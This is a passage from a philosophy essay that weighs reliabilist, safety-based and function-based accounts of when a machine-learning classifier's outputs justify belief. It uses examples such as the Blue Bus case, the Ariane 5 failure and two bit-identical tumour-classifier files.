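Durán responds that Duede treats reliability largely as a matter of how people design and implement algorithms, whereas Durán himself asks when someone should keep, suspend or revise her belief that an algorithm is reliable. This distinguishes their projects but doesn't answer Duede. A simpler reply for a reliabilist is to accept Duede's conclusion. If experiments on a model show where it succeeds, they are evidence of its reliability, whether or not philosophers should call the resulting justification new.

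### Vandenburgh: the right answer for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a reliable model can justify beliefs, but he thinks that trusting it requires more. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief.
2. It is appropriate to believe something, stop inquiring and act on it only if one knows it.
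3. So a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
4. Knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false.
5. A model that relies on the wrong features can be accurate without giving its users safe beliefs.
6. So a model can be reliable without being trustworthy.

Vandenburgh supports the second step with a familiar legal example. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but a court shouldn't hold it liable on that evidence alone. A COVID-19 classifier that responds to the empty space above a patient's shoulders may offer similar evidence, since the space has no direct bearing on whether the patient is ill.

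To test for safety, researchers can change an irrelevant feature and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model identifies gulls by the water behind them. If it would also label a warbler a gull when there is water behind it, its correct answers about gulls may be unsafe. But responding to an irrelevant feature doesn't always make a model unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a model with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, which is supposed to report x. It calculates

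z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if and only if z exceeds 0.5. When both inputs are 1, y affects the calculation, but the model gives the right answer for every possible pair.

A reliabilist has a good reply to many of Vandenburgh's cases. In one, a detector mistakes SARS for COVID-19. Suppose it flags everyone who has either disease, and no one else. In a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, 99 per cent of its flags are right. In a second hospital, with 100 COVID-19 patients and 50 SARS patients, only 67 per cent are right. The correct flags are less safe in the second hospital, but the detector is also less reliable there, so the problem would show up in a record from that hospital.

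The gull case works the same way if warblers often appear over water, since the record will include the model's errors. If they almost never do, it is less clear that the model could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh mentions Mishra's related response that worrying evidence about a model's features matters only if those features make the model unreliable in practice. Vandenburgh also acknowledges that training for accuracy may sometimes lead a model to use the right features.

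The Blue Bus case still suggests that a high probability isn't the same as knowledge. But courts have special reasons to require evidence about the particular defendant. A doctor may reasonably order a harmless follow-up scan when a tumour is 80 per cent likely, without claiming to know it is there. Vandenburgh's argument is therefore more convincing about knowledge than about reliance in general.

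Requiring beliefs to be safe doesn't favour function over a record of accuracy. Graham's lowest three grades don't require safety, and a model can acquire a function by relying on a letter in the corner of an X-ray. Neither proper function nor average reliability is enough to make a belief safe.

### What could function add to a record?

A theory of functions provides a standard for malfunction, which lets us distinguish a classifier with damaged parameters from an undamaged one operating outside its normal conditions.

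Engineers can already draw this distinction. They can compare the file with the original and run it again on the old test scans. If it gives the old answers but does badly on new patients, the conditions have changed. Durán's search for faulty indicators also lets people diagnose failures without assigning functions to the program.

A record presupposes some aim, because nobody can count successes without deciding what success is. If success means raising money, the classifier that the hospital kept for the revenue from its false alarms could have an excellent record. But a patient can choose correct diagnosis as the standard because that is what she needs, so the standard doesn't have to come from the classifier's history.

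Function might instead explain why a system's success is no accident. Success could be accidental because a poor classifier got lucky on its test, or because a good one came about by luck. More testing rules out the first kind of accident, but selection alone doesn't. If someone makes a million files that give arbitrary yes-or-no answers about 20 scans, about one file should get all 20 right, since each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,050,000. Suppose a hospital keeps that file and deletes the rest. The file's success explains why it still exists, so on Garson's theory it seems to have a function, yet it has only an even chance of being right about the next scan.

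Graham could deny that this file has the function of being *reliably* right. But we would have to test it on new scans to find out, and the results would already show whether it is reliable. Feedback adds more when it continues. If a hospital regularly compares a classifier's answers with biopsies and replaces the classifier when its accuracy drops, that explains why the hospital's diagnoses stay accurate. But ordinary monitoring provides the same explanation without appealing to function, and Durán includes maintenance among the things that make a system reliable.

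A record of accuracy most needs supplementing when we choose the conditions in which to assess reliability. Durán requires reliability over an appropriate range of cases, which leaves open what makes a range appropriate. In his 2025 paper, Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman's view that measuring reliability requires a method for choosing the range. Graham's account provides one, which is to choose the conditions that explain past success.

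The Ariane 5 rocket shows how useful it can be to know why a system has worked. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software converted a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one. On its first flight, the Ariane 5 reached a velocity too large for 16 bits, and about 37 seconds after launch it veered off course and destroyed itself. No number of successes on the Ariane 4 could show that the software would work at the higher velocity. But someone who knew that it had worked because the Ariane 4's velocities fit in 16 bits could have predicted that it would fail at larger ones.

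Engineers could have learned this by checking the software against the new rocket's flight path, without appealing to functions. Testers can also choose the range directly, by sampling the cases in which people plan to use a system. For a hospital with plenty of recent patients, this is better than reconstructing the classifier's history. That history is more useful when no suitable sample exists, as when a new engine has just gone on sale. Even then, experts can only use it to suggest where a model may fail, because they can be wrong about which differences matter.

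### Two identical files

Suppose a hospital has two disks. One holds a tumour classifier that its developers kept because it worked well. A fault has filled the other with random bits that happen to match the first disk exactly. If the classifier has a million parameters of 16 bits each, the probability of such a match is 1 in 2^16,000,000, so nobody will ever come across one. The second file is like Swampman, except that it doesn't raise the question of whether it has a mind.

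The copy plausibly inherits a function because it descends from a file that people kept for its successes, while the file made by chance has no such history. Yet both files give the same answer if the same software runs them on the same scan. Suppose the developers tested their original, but the hospital hasn't tested either disk.

| Theory | Before the hospital tests the files | After both pass the same good test |
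|---|---|---|
| Simple process reliabilism | Both can justify beliefs, unless the user has a defeater | Both can |
| Durán's definition, read strictly | Only the copy can, because nobody designed the other file | Only the copy can |
| The task-relative definition of 2026 | Both can, subject to defeaters | Both can |
| Duede's requirements | A test score isn't enough for the copy, and the other file has none | A test score isn't enough for either |
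| Vandenburgh's safety condition | Only the copy can give knowledge, if it is robust | Both can, if they are robust |
| Graham's theory of functions, applied to the files | Only the copy has a function | The other file can acquire one if people keep it because it is right |

The strict reading of Durán's definition comes from his requirement that people specify, code, implement and maintain a reliable system in accordance with the indicators. Nobody specified or coded the chance-made file, so if the indicators are necessary for reliability, its answers can never justify a belief, even though they always match the copy's. That is hard to accept, so it seems better to treat the indicators as ways to produce and assess reliability. A system could then be reliable without them, though we would seldom have reason to expect it to be.

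Vandenburgh's condition does not separate the files if the hospital would have thrown away one that failed testing. The random bits could easily have come out differently, and most of the alternatives would have given worthless answers, but the hospital would not now be relying on one of those. Its reliance on this file is therefore not a matter of luck, even though the file came about by luck.

For a user who doesn't know that the files match, their histories are important evidence. Suppose she counts a classifier as good if it is right 95 per cent of the time, and assumes that a file that isn't good is right half the time. She gives the copy an 80 per cent chance of being good and the other file a one-in-a-million chance. Before testing, she should rely only on the copy.

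She then tests both on 100 scans, half of which show tumours, and each gets 95 right. This result is about 3 × 10²¹ times as likely from a good classifier as from one that is right half the time. Even the chance-made file now has odds of about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1 of being good. If she knew that the file came from random bits, she should start with a far lower probability and would need a longer test, but the same kind of evidence.

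She could also compare the disks bit by bit. Once she knew they matched, the developers' whole record for the copy would apply to the other file, including whatever they had learned about where the copy fails. The files' different histories would then give her no reason to believe one diagnosis over the other.

Graham's premises don't require her to treat the diagnoses differently either, because the relevant process is her own. Suppose she has relied on the copy for years, through a habit that has the right function, and someone secretly replaces the copy with the chance-made file. Her habit still functions normally. The new file has the same parameters that explained her past success, so she is still in normal conditions on any reasonable view of what is relevantly similar.

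She does have one practical reason to prefer the copy. The other disk has already filled itself with random bits once, and if that happens again, the new file will almost certainly be useless.
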